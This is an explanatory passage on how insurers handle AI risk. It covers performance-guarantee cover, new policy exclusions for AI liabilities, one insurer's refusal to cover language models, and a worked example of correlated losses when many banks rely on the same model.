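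Some insurers collect evidence of how well an AI system performs. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses when an AI tool does worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay out. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and bases the price on how likely its performance is to get worse. Such a policy needs an agreed measure of performance, so it suits errors the customer can count better than flaws nobody has thought of. Insurers publish few prices for these policies, so it is hard to know how much they reward careful testing.

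Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover* (2025) that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's wording would rule out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A policy that a firm has held for years may therefore not cover its newest AI system.

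Mosaic, a specialist insurer, declines to cover the risks of large language models because their outputs are "too much of a black box", as Dennis Bertram of the company told the Financial Times. But insurers have long covered things they couldn't fully explain, including the effects of medicines, by relying on records of past claims. They have few such records for new AI systems, and each new model makes the existing records less useful.

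Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 10% chance of losing $300 million. If every bank has built its own model, the insurer should expect about ten losses, or $3 billion, and the chance of more than 20 is less than one in 1,000. If all 100 rent the same model, the average is still $3 billion, but the insurer has a 10% chance of having to pay $30 billion. Studying the shared model could cut that chance to about 2%, but the insurer would still need to have $30 billion available.
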